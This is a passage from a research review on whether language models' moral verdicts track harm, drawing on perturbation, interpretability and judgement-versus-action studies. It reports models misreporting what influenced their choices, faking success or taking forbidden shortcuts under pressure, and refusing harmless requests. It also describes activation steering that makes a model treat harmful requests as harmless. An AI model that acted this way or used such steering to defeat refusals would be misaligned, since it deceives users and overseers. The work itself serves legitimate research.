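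Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same additions shifted people's choices by 8 points for consequences, 11 for emotion and 12 for relationships.

A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the additions as people did. One small model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but the sizes of its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 65%, but its correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.50. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they support testing directly how a model's verdicts respond to such additions, rather than inferring it from agreement on the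 original dilemmas.

Sauter and Schirmer wanted to keep the underlying outcomes fixed, so their additions made harm more prominent without changing what happens in the story. The additions resemble the reminders of possible mishaps that Stanley and colleagues gave to people. The results show that drawing attention to a harm can change a model's choice, but they don't show that the choice depends on whether the harm exists. Sauter and Schirmer also calculated each shift by comparing the longer version with the original, so an unknown part of the shift could come from adding text, regardless of what it said.

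In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and academia, tested how relevant and irrelevant additions to a conversation affect a model's advice. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice about one of 200 dilemmas. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all much more capable than most of those in the other studies. In each conversation the user gave one reason for the action and one against it. The user then talked about the weather in some conversations, and in others raised a new fact that another model had written to count against the advice so far. A judge model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

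The weather made no difference to the advice on average, but new facts moved it by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas, roughly the distance from "it depends" to recommending most of the action. Claude Opus 4.6's advice changed least. In dilemmas about what an AI system should do, reasons in favour of acting shifted its advice by only 0.15, although it still responded to reasons against acting.

This result is the most encouraging evidence that verdicts track relevant facts, but it offers little evidence about harm in particular. In one example, the model advises a guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, and the guest replies that there is no wifi and they are leaving in two hours. These facts make exposing the practices harder without changing who gets hurt. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their additions mix moral and factual information.

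The weather is also a very easy distraction to ignore. A sentence about the cat's favourite chair would be a harder control for the cushion story, because it is on topic but has no bearing on harm. An average change of zero can hide individual changes that cancel out, so researchers should report how many verdicts changed as well as the average.

Other irrelevant features had clear effects. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and the reason that came last usually had more influence. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. Some of these changes may be random variation, because the researchers did not repeat the conversations, but chance wouldn't favour the later reason. When the user stated a preference, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by an average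 of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant movement.

Given these results, it is better to write the fact that removes the harm into the story from the start, in the same position as the control sentence, and to present each version in a new conversation. If the user instead says in a second message that the fur is sterile, the verdict may soften because the fact came last, or because the user seems to be defending Ines.

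### Stable answers that are no better

A model that always answered "wrong" would pass every test that changes only irrelevant facts. A stable verdict is useful only if it also changes when relevant facts change. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that training can improve one of these properties without improving the other.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each one forced a choice between two duties. A small model, Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters, wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. The model then compared these arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the kind of argument that won. The researchers hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better.

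| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options trade places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model wrote more sentences with "must" and "should", gave fewer hedged answers and was less affected by the order of the options. It was no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at understanding fables.

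De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got an even steadier result without training, by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. The share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options fell to 2.1%, and the model sided with both narrators less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, and it called 32 of 587 easy cases impossible to resolve, up from 5.

These results come from one small model, and none of the measures concerns harm directly. They still show why a researcher can't infer from a verdict's steadiness alone that it rests on the facts. A developer could train a model until its verdict about Ines no longer changed with the day of the week or the order of the options, and the verdict might still be the same whether or not the dye gave her flatmate a rash.

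## Looking for harm assessments inside the model

A model can reach a steady verdict in very different ways, so some researchers look at what happens inside it before it answers. They need an open model, which anyone can download and run. They can then record every number the model computes between reading about Ines and replying, which psychologists cannot do with a student.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers call activations. Information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last word of a story can reflect the whole story.

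Single numbers in the list rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers compare whole lists. Suppose that a list had only two numbers. Stories in which someone gets hurt average (4, 1), and similar stories in which nobody does average (1, 2). A direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = (4, 1) - (1, 2) = (3, -1)$$

To score a new story, the researcher multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and adds the results. A story at (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. Harmful stories score 11 on average and harmless stories score 1, so the new story's score is closer to the harmful average.

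A probe is a separate formula that predicts a label, such as "harmful", from the activations alone. Researchers fit it to examples whose labels they know. The score above, with a cut-off halfway at 6, is a very simple probe.

A score shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can steer the model by adding the direction to the activations while it runs, turning (1, 2) into (4, 1), and checking whether the answer changes. They can also subtract the direction or remove it altogether, and check the answer again.

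### Harmful requests and refused requests

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, applied these methods to three open chat models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They wanted to know whether a model that refuses a request has also classed it as harmful. A model can do one without the other, because models sometimes refuse innocent requests that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy.

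The software behind a chat model adds a few formatting markers after the user's words. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request itself and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers. In each place they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and for harmless requests that it had answered. They then compared other requests with the two averages:

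$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here h is the list of activations for the request, and each μ is one of the averages. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a positive s means the request is closer to the harmful group.

Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused were closer on average to the harmless group at the end of the request, but closer to the refused group at the end of the whole prompt. Harmful requests that the model had answered showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the end of the prompt.

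Zhao and colleagues also used the first score to classify requests one by one, which can reveal exceptions that averages hide. With this method, 100% of the wrongly refused requests were classified as harmless in Llama 2, 92% in Qwen2 and 79% in Llama 3. The method was less accurate for harmful requests that the models had answered, with 94% classified as harmful in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. This is good evidence that a model can refuse a request without classing it as harmful, and weaker evidence that it can class a request as harmful and still help.

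Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals. Because both directions can lead to refusals, this result doesn't show that they do different things.

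The reply-inversion task tests whether steering changes the model's assessment of harm or only its inclination to refuse. After the request, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the answer should switch to "Certainly" if steering makes the model treat the request as harmful, but stay "No" if steering only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

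| Direction added to a harmless request | Reply to the request alone | Reply to the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Often switches to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays at "No" |

With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The design rules out a direction that merely makes the model more negative or more agreeable, since neither could produce both refusals and "Certainly".

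The comparison isn't perfectly even, though. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the harm question, but they added the refusal direction to the entire prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the entire prompt as well would have made the comparison cleaner.

### How far this carries for acts in a story

The harmfulness of a request depends on what might happen if the model helps. Ines has already made her cushion and isn't asking the model for anything, so a direction that Zhao and colleagues calculated from requests may not respond to harm in her story. They also compared harmfulness with refusal, not with a moral verdict.

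It is also unclear how closely "harmfulness" in these experiments relates to anyone getting hurt. Zhao and colleagues calculated separate directions for several categories of harmful request, then tried to make Qwen2 treat requests about hate, harassment and violence as harmless. Subtracting that category's own direction worked in 100% of cases, as did subtracting the direction for adult content, while subtracting the one for political campaigning worked in 32%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may perceive adult content and the hate, harassment and violence category in a similar way. But political campaigning and adult content need not injure anyone, so the categories may share the property that developers want an assistant to avoid them. A direction that represents this property would respond to incest between siblings whatever precautions they took.

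Two other versions of the inverted question are directly relevant to the difference between harm and verdict. One asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing, and the other asked whether it conflicted with ethical standards. Steering with the harmfulness direction had a similar effect on both. This fits the harm-first account, in which the model judged the requests unethical because it now classed them as harmful. It also fits the common-cause account, in which the direction represents badness in general and affects every such answer directly.

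The classifier also transferred poorly to new material. On texts OpenAI had assembled to test content filters, it detected only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts with Qwen2 and 25% to 53% with Llama 3, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added examples from the same source, it detected more than 80% in every category. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports the same weakness in probes for malicious requests. These probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources, apparently because they had learned superficial patterns. Measuring harm in stories therefore requires a probe tested on stories.

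### Models that mix one kind of bad with another

A harm direction might instead be a direction for badness in general, so it matters how well models distinguish different kinds of good and bad. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, then wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's moral ratings of these sentences were almost uncorrelated with their grammar ratings (0.05).

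Many models mixed up grammar and morality. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

In a second set, the same deeds took place near an object, such as a cheap or expensive watch, and the models rated the object's economic value. The table shows how closely some models' ratings matched the right standard and how closely they matched people's moral ratings of the deeds.

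| Model | Grammar rating and people's grammar ratings | Grammar rating and people's moral ratings | Economic rating and shop price | Economic rating and people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Moral value affected the ratings of grammar and economic value, but moral ratings hardly changed with the grammar or the price. Large closed models did not show this effect in their answers. The grammar result is firmer than the economic one because people rated the same sentences. For economic value, the standard was the price of the object, but a model that had to rate a whole sentence may have been valuing the action as well.

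Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in the activations, both in chat models and in versions trained only to predict text, so post-training isn't needed to produce it. They calculated a moral direction from 48 virtuous and 48 harmful deeds and reversed the activations along it while the models gave their ratings. (Removing the direction had not worked reliably.) In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between economic ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and the grammar ratings also improved, so moral information had been distorting these unrelated judgements.

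A model's answer about harm could be distorted in the same way. It might rate the cat-fur cushion as harmful because it classes the act as wrong, as in the verdict-first account, much as Qwen2.5 gives wicked sentences lower grammar ratings. We can't test this with Cho and colleagues' moral direction, because the bad deeds they used to calculate it were harmful as well as wrong.

Judgements of harm and wrongness may even share the same components. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used pairs of phrases such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and greeting or avoiding the host of a party. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To measure how much a head contributed to the model's evaluation, they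 copied its output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase.

In each model, the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases accounted for the same share of the effect on phrases about manners, prudence, taste and evidence as on moral phrases when the prompt included the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, they also accounted for about the same share when something good or bad happened to a person and there was no conduct to judge. So a model seems to use many of the same parts to represent a misfortune as bad and a misdeed as wrong. Those parts may still carry different information in the two cases, but a researcher who finds a component that responds to harm can't assume that it responds only to harm.

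### Where moral categories appear

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five categories of moral foundations theory, calling harm "care" and purity "sanctity". They used seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, testing a version of each trained only to predict text and another with post-training. For each category, they calculated a direction from about 200 short scenarios, then used it to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled.

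In all seven text-only models, posts about each foundation scored higher on its direction than control posts did. Yu and colleagues infer that models acquire these categories from predicting text, and that post-training only adjusts them. But the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. In the model with the clearest separation, Qwen2.5 7B, a post about a foundation outscored a control post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the text-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, control posts scored higher in a third of the layers.

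Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features, to find where the categories are clearest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that best matched the moral directions were around the middle of the 32 layers, at layer 19 in the text-only version and layer 15 after post-training. In Qwen3 30B, they were near the end. Some features were quite specific, such as one that responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another that responded to emotional distress.

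Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they filled in a moral questionnaire. Adding a foundation's direction raised agreement with the matching items, and in 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs the change was nearly proportional to the amount added. The directions therefore affect what the models endorse, but the questionnaire had no questions about whether anybody gets hurt.

Sanctity, the foundation that covers most harmless-taboo cases, was usually the furthest from the others and stood apart in 12 of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over Gray's account, which is based on harm. This support is weak because scenarios about corpses and bullying differ in subject matter, and a model would need to tell them apart even if it condemned both for being harmful. Gray's group also expects people to see different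 harms in different acts. To count against the harm-based account, a model would have to condemn a sanctity violation while its harm assessment stays low and plays no part in the verdict. Yu and colleagues caution in their appendix against reading the results as a direct test of moral foundations theory in humans.

### An experiment with the cat-fur cushion

An experiment on harmless-taboo cases could use Zhao and colleagues' methods with different material.

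1. Write a few hundred pairs of ordinary stories in which only the harm differs, such as the jumper cushion with and without the irritating dye. Calculate a harm direction from the activations at the end of each story, before any question appears.
2. Calculate a taboo direction from pairs in which nobody gets hurt, such as the fur cushion and the jumper cushion.
3. Check the harm direction on new ordinary stories with other kinds of harm.
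4. Score the harmless-taboo cases on the harm direction.
5. Ask for the harm answer and the verdict in separate conversations, with the harm direction added, subtracted or left alone. Do the same with the taboo direction and with random directions of equal size.

The harm direction is derived only from ordinary acts, so it can't reflect the difference between taboo and permitted ones. Scoring the story before the model reads the question also matters, because a question about harm might itself prompt the model to come up with some.

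Take the invented model B, which gave the fur cushion 65 for harm and 60 for wrongness. The experiment could end in several ways.

| Harm score before any question | Subtracting the harm direction lowers | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both answers | The verdict depends on assessed harm, or the direction represents badness in general. |
| High | Only the harm answer | The model registers harm, but its verdict rests on something else. |
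| High | Neither answer | The direction picks up information that the model does not use here. |
| Low | Neither answer | The harm in the model's answer probably entered after the question, perhaps by way of the verdict. |

A third question, about how well the cushion is sewn, can help interpret the ambiguous first result. If subtracting the direction also raises the model's rating of the sewing, the direction probably represents badness in general.

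No published study appears to have run this experiment. Zhao and colleagues worked with requests. Liga and colleagues used moral phrases about harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but none about harmless taboos. Tak and colleagues altered activations to push models towards disgust, but did not do the same for harm.

### What would justify calling it a belief

Zhao and colleagues call their score the model's "internal belief of harmfulness". The score measures which of two groups of requests a new request more closely resembles, and people disagree about what else would be needed to call this a belief.

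Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next word. Some critics think that predicting words rules out having beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth along the way. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. They leave open whether any model does this, and propose four standards for deciding: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

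Accuracy means being right in cases where the answer is settled. A harm reading should be high for the boy on the swing and low for the girl dressed in blue. The case of Julie and Mark can't test accuracy, since people disagree about whether the siblings will suffer. A reading can also be accurate for the wrong reason, because in any list of clear cases the harmful acts also tend to be violent, condemned and described in unpleasant words. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that distinguished true statements from false ones. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations. A harm probe has the same fault if it gives a high score to "The dye did not give her flatmate a rash."

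Coherence is consistency across sentences whose meanings are related. The reading should stay the same when the researcher rewords the story, and should reverse when the researcher negates the sentence about the rash. This standard isn't enough by itself either, because a state could be perfectly coherent and still represent what most people would say about harm rather than the model's own assessment.

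Uniformity requires the same reading to work for a rash, a bereavement and a lost job. Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence against a single harm belief, at least in Qwen2. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The harm direction for political campaigning also often failed to change judgements about violence.

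The standard of use is the most important one for a two-part test, because a probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Activations hold a great deal of information about the text, and a probe is a formula fitted to thousands of numbers, which lets it extract much of that information whether or not the model uses it.

Liga and colleagues found that models could tell a moral matter from a breach of manners, but that their moral verdicts hardly depended on this distinction. When asked what kind of standard a phrase involved, such as morality or etiquette, the models favoured the human raters' answer 81% to 92% of the time. In eight models, the researchers tried removing the direction that carried this information. The preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

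Steering gives better evidence than a probe that the model uses a harm assessment, but a large steering change can push activations outside their normal range and produce effects that never occur otherwise. Copying activations from the story without the dye into the story with it keeps them closer to that range. Liga and colleagues note that copying can also identify the wrong component, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone.

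Of the four standards, Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence for use, because steering changed the models' answers about harm. They did not test whether steering changed a verdict on an act. A harm reading that met all four standards would give researchers something like a credulity check for models. If the reading stayed low for the cat-fur cushion while the model answered that somebody would be hurt, researchers would have grounds to trust the reading over the answer. They would have no good reason to prefer either if the reading had passed only a test of accuracy.

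## Comparing the verdict with the model's reasons and choices

Outside researchers cannot read the activations of a closed model such as GPT-5, but they can ask it why it judges an act wrong and see how it responds when a user asks for help with that act.

In the dumbfounding interviews, some people ran out of reasons for condemning Julie and Mark, but a language model rarely runs out because it can nearly always generate another plausible sentence. The fact that a model gives a reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason affected its verdict, and researchers need to test whether it did.

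### Reasons before and after the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, tests for this with two conditions that researchers can check from the text alone. The reasoning must support the answer that follows it, and changing the reasoning must be able to change the answer.

Suppose a model reasons that cat fur carries disease and concludes that Ines's cat-fur cushion is wrong. A researcher then replaces the sentence about disease with one saying that the fur is clean, and lets the model finish. If the model still condemns the cushion, the claim about disease probably had little to do with the verdict.

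*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave before a decision with those they gave after one. The researchers wrote 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with failed brakes, like those that Oh and Demberg used. In one condition the model reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save, and in the other it chose first and then explained. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight concern consequences, such as the number of lives saved, and eight concern duties, such as treating everyone equally.

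| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about consequences | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Reasons about duties | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

(The percentages are conversions of the published averages, which give the difference between the two shares.)

On average, slightly more than half of the reasons models gave before answering were about consequences, despite the abstract's claim that such reasoning tends to favour duties. Reasons about duties were more common only in dilemmas about gender and, narrowly, social status. Four of the six models trained to reason before answering also relied mostly on consequences. The firmer result is that models appealed to consequences more often when explaining a decision they had already made than when reasoning before answering.

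Harm is a consequence, so the same shift could affect the cushion case. A model that gives its verdict before explaining it may cite harm that it would not have mentioned if it had reasoned first. A researcher who reads only the explanation would then conclude that the verdict was based on harm. This extrapolates from trolley problems, which all involve deaths rather than harmless taboos. The categories also don't isolate harm, because "Save the vulnerable" counts as a duty even though a model might save a child because the child would suffer most.

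The shift also doesn't prove that the later explanations are unfaithful, because the decisions changed too. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often. If such a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals and explains that the doctor will help more people, this appeal to a consequence may be the true explanation of its choice. Samway and colleagues suspect instead that the models decided by learned associations with age or status and then built a justification. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

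Samway and colleagues have some evidence that reasons given before a decision are more trustworthy. How often a model mentioned a given reason correlated with how often it saved the larger group, and the correlation was stronger when the reasons came first. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. Because the correlation compares whole models, it also can't show that a reason affected any particular decision. The rise from 0.64 to 0.79 is better evidence that reasoning first affects decisions, since the dilemmas were the same and only the instructions about order differed, but it doesn't identify which reasons were responsible.

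### Justifications that come apart from choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within a single reply. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the story of Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 replies. Language models then sorted the replies into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' replies, compared with roughly 20% of the human reference distribution.

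For most models, the stage of the justification roughly matched the stage of the choice. The overall association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, consistently justified their choices with lofty principles while choosing options that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages. They call this moral decoupling and propose that alignment training teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning but not to reason that way.

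They also say that their experiment can't prove this. It shows that the language and the training go together, but they think evidence from inside the models would be needed to show that one caused the other. They add that the scoring may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward. A model trained to mention rights and dignity will score highly whether or not they affected its choice.

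Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their decisions, because someone at any stage may say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. A mismatch between a "stage 6" reason and a "stage 4" choice therefore also depends on a disputable way of classifying choices. A plainer contradiction would be better evidence, for example if a model answered that only harm matters and that the cushion hurts nobody, but still judged it wrong.

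A model's statement that a choice is difficult may also not match how it chooses. *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, a press release from Harvard's Ash Center, describes a study in which four models reported that tragic trade-offs were difficult, yet all four chose the same option in nearly 87% of trials. People who are undecided choose roughly at random in such cases. The researchers see the models' expressions of difficulty as a performance. But a person can agonise over a decision and still make the same choice every time, so this is weaker evidence of a misleading explanation than a contradiction would be.

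An explanation can also misstate what influenced the model. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested cues meant to push a model towards one option. Some cues significantly changed its choices in the opposite direction. In 78% of those cases, which came from questions about triage and social bias, the model acknowledged the cue but reported that its choice didn't depend on it.

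This figure probably overstates how often the reports were false. If a cue changes 15 choices in 100, the other 85 would have been the same without it, so a denial of influence is true in most replies. The effect is visible only in the total number of changed choices, so a researcher is unlikely to find it by reading the explanations one at a time.

The same audit recorded the main reason in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning about everyday dilemmas. Harm, care or safety was the main reason in 34% of replies without an added cue and in 16% with one. Other text in the prompt can evidently make references to harm much rarer. A count of harm-based reasons therefore needs the same controls for wording and added text as a count of verdicts.

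A model may match human verdicts perfectly but for different reasons. In a toll booth example from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models all rejected an excuse. Most people said the excuse had no bearing on the duty in question, while the models classified the case as morally wrong, apparently because it mentioned a stolen car. A model might likewise agree with people about Ines's cushion but give "cruelty to animals" as its reason, although the cat died of old age.

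### Using the reasons in a two-part test

A researcher can use a model's explanation to choose which harm to remove from the story, such as disease spread by the fur. If the model still gives the same verdict, the explanation was probably not faithful, however sensible it sounded.

It also helps to record when harm first comes up. Suppose that harm appears in 15% of the reasoning a model produces before its verdict on the cushion, but in 60% of the explanations it gives afterwards. We would then have reason to doubt that most of the harm-based explanations give the source of the verdict, though some still could, because a model can use information that it never writes down.

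Editing the reasoning, as in *RFEval*, tests its influence more directly, but a model may go along with nearly any sentence that appears in its own reasoning, just as its second answer tends to agree with its first. If "the fur is clean, so nobody will fall ill" softens the verdict, the researcher should also try a replacement unrelated to harm, such as "the cushion is blue, so it will match the sofa". If both soften the verdict equally, the cause is the edit itself or its approving tone, not the absence of disease. Even a successful edit shows only that a statement about harm *can* change the verdict. Whether such statements normally do so depends on how often the model writes them unprompted.

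### Asking a model what it would do

A model's verdict on other people's conduct should also have some bearing on what it does itself. The simplest way to check is to ask the model. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models answered three questions about a person who witnesses a crime: Is it right to report it? Do people report it? Do you report it? The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits from strangers to close relatives.

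On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time to the first and third questions, but only about half the time to the second. Their stated decisions therefore followed their verdicts rather than their predictions about people. When the culprit was the witness's best friend, who had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

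This is useful evidence that a model responds to "do you" and "do people" as different questions. The agreement between verdict and decision is less impressive, partly because two unrelated questions that each draw "yes" 90% of the time will agree in 82% of cases by chance. Also, "Do you report it?" elicits only a stated intention. The model has no real crime to report or friendship to risk, so its answer may just repeat the verdict in the first person.

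A model's choice is more like an action when the model can use tools. *Principled Under Pressure* cites a 2025 experiment in which nine models first said what was right in a dilemma, then faced the same dilemma as agents that could call tools. In 47.6% of 351 pairs of responses, the model's choice as an agent differed from its first answer. The experiment used only one reply for each choice, so an unknown share of these reversals is due to chance.

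### Measuring the gap between judgement and action

*Principled Under Pressure*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, handles random variation more carefully. Its main set contains 248 scenarios, half written by Claude and half by GPT, in which pressure tempts someone to break a moral norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room is 38 minutes, but the hospital earns a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. She can enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes, or ask for more time.

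The model meets each scenario in two separate conversations:

1. As an observer, it reads about Dana, reasons, and says which option is right.
2. As the agent, it reads "You are Dana" and replies with a single letter. It does this 32 times, with the options in a new order each time.

The model shows a gap between verdict and choice if it consistently judges one option right but usually picks the option that breaks the norm. OLMo 3 7B, for instance, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when answering as Dana, it entered the false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 replies.

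Some of this gap would exist without any temptation, because the model reasons before judging but not before acting. Each scenario therefore has a twin with the pressure removed. OLMo 3 acted against its judgement in 19% of the scenarios and 10% of the twins. The 95% interval for the paired difference runs from 0 to 19 percentage points. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to each letter, also showed a difference of 5.4 points (interval 2.1 to 8.6). The scenarios were selected because the model gave in to the pressure at least some of the time, so these figures don't estimate how often it acts against its judgement in general.

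Post-training makes a large difference to whether a model's actions match its verdicts. Across a wider set of scenarios, pressure produced a gap between verdict and action in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. The experiment detected no such gap in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same pretrained Llama. A mismatch can therefore result from one developer's training methods rather than from something common to language models.

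If a model's actions are especially sensitive to harm, the gap should be smallest in scenarios where breaking the norm hurts somebody who isn't present. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the gap in these scenarios from the gap in three other kinds, and registered the test before any of the scenarios existed.

| Pressure on the model | Acts against its judgement |
|---|---|
| To fake success at a task | 22% |
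| To take a forbidden shortcut | 14% |
| To favour its own group | 21% |
| To succeed at a third party's expense | 22% |

The difference was −0.04, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.16, so the gap in the harm scenarios could be up to 27 points larger than in the others or up to 16 points smaller. A reduction of 16 points would close most of the gap, which is only about 20 points. Reblitz-Richardson also estimates that the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points, which is twice the size of the gap. The test would therefore probably have missed the effect even if harm had closed the gap completely.

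### When the rule and the victim are on opposite sides

In most of those scenarios, following the norm also hurts fewer people, so a model that follows rules makes the same choice as one that minimizes harm. To distinguish the two, Reblitz-Richardson used another 264 scenarios, which Claude and GPT also wrote. In each, a written rule requires approval before an action, but waiting for approval will let an absent third party suffer a loss. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but is too late to prevent the loss. One Claude model and one GPT model had to agree that following the rule was the more harmful option.

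Reasoning moved all three tested models away from protecting the third party. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 25% when it reasoned first. Of its 44 direct switches between breaking the rule and following it, 42 were towards following it. OLMo 3 also moved towards following the rule, while Llama 3.1 moved towards contacting the approver. When GPT-OSS's immediate and reasoned choices conflicted, its separate judgement matched one of them in 31 cases, and in 25 of those it matched the reasoned choice.

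These results are the closest the experiment comes to a two-part test. They suggest that a model's verdict and its considered action can agree while both follow a rule, even when doing so harms someone. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either is based on harm.

The result is limited because the tested models may have underestimated the harm. Other models rated it, and nobody asked the tested models how much harm they expected. Asking each tested model what it expects to happen to the third party would help to settle this. All the scenarios also concern approval rules, which exist partly to prevent harm, so a model might follow one to prevent harm.

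### What a mismatch can mean

GPT-5 was willing to help with taboo acts that it condemned. This is a different kind of mismatch, because the user performs the act and the model only assists. There are at least three possible explanations.

The verdict may be insincere, meaning that nothing else the model does depends on it. The model may give weight to the user's right to decide, as a shop assistant does when selling a hat they think is ugly. Or post-training may have taught the model to base refusals on harm, so that it helps with anything that looks safe, regardless of its moral verdict.

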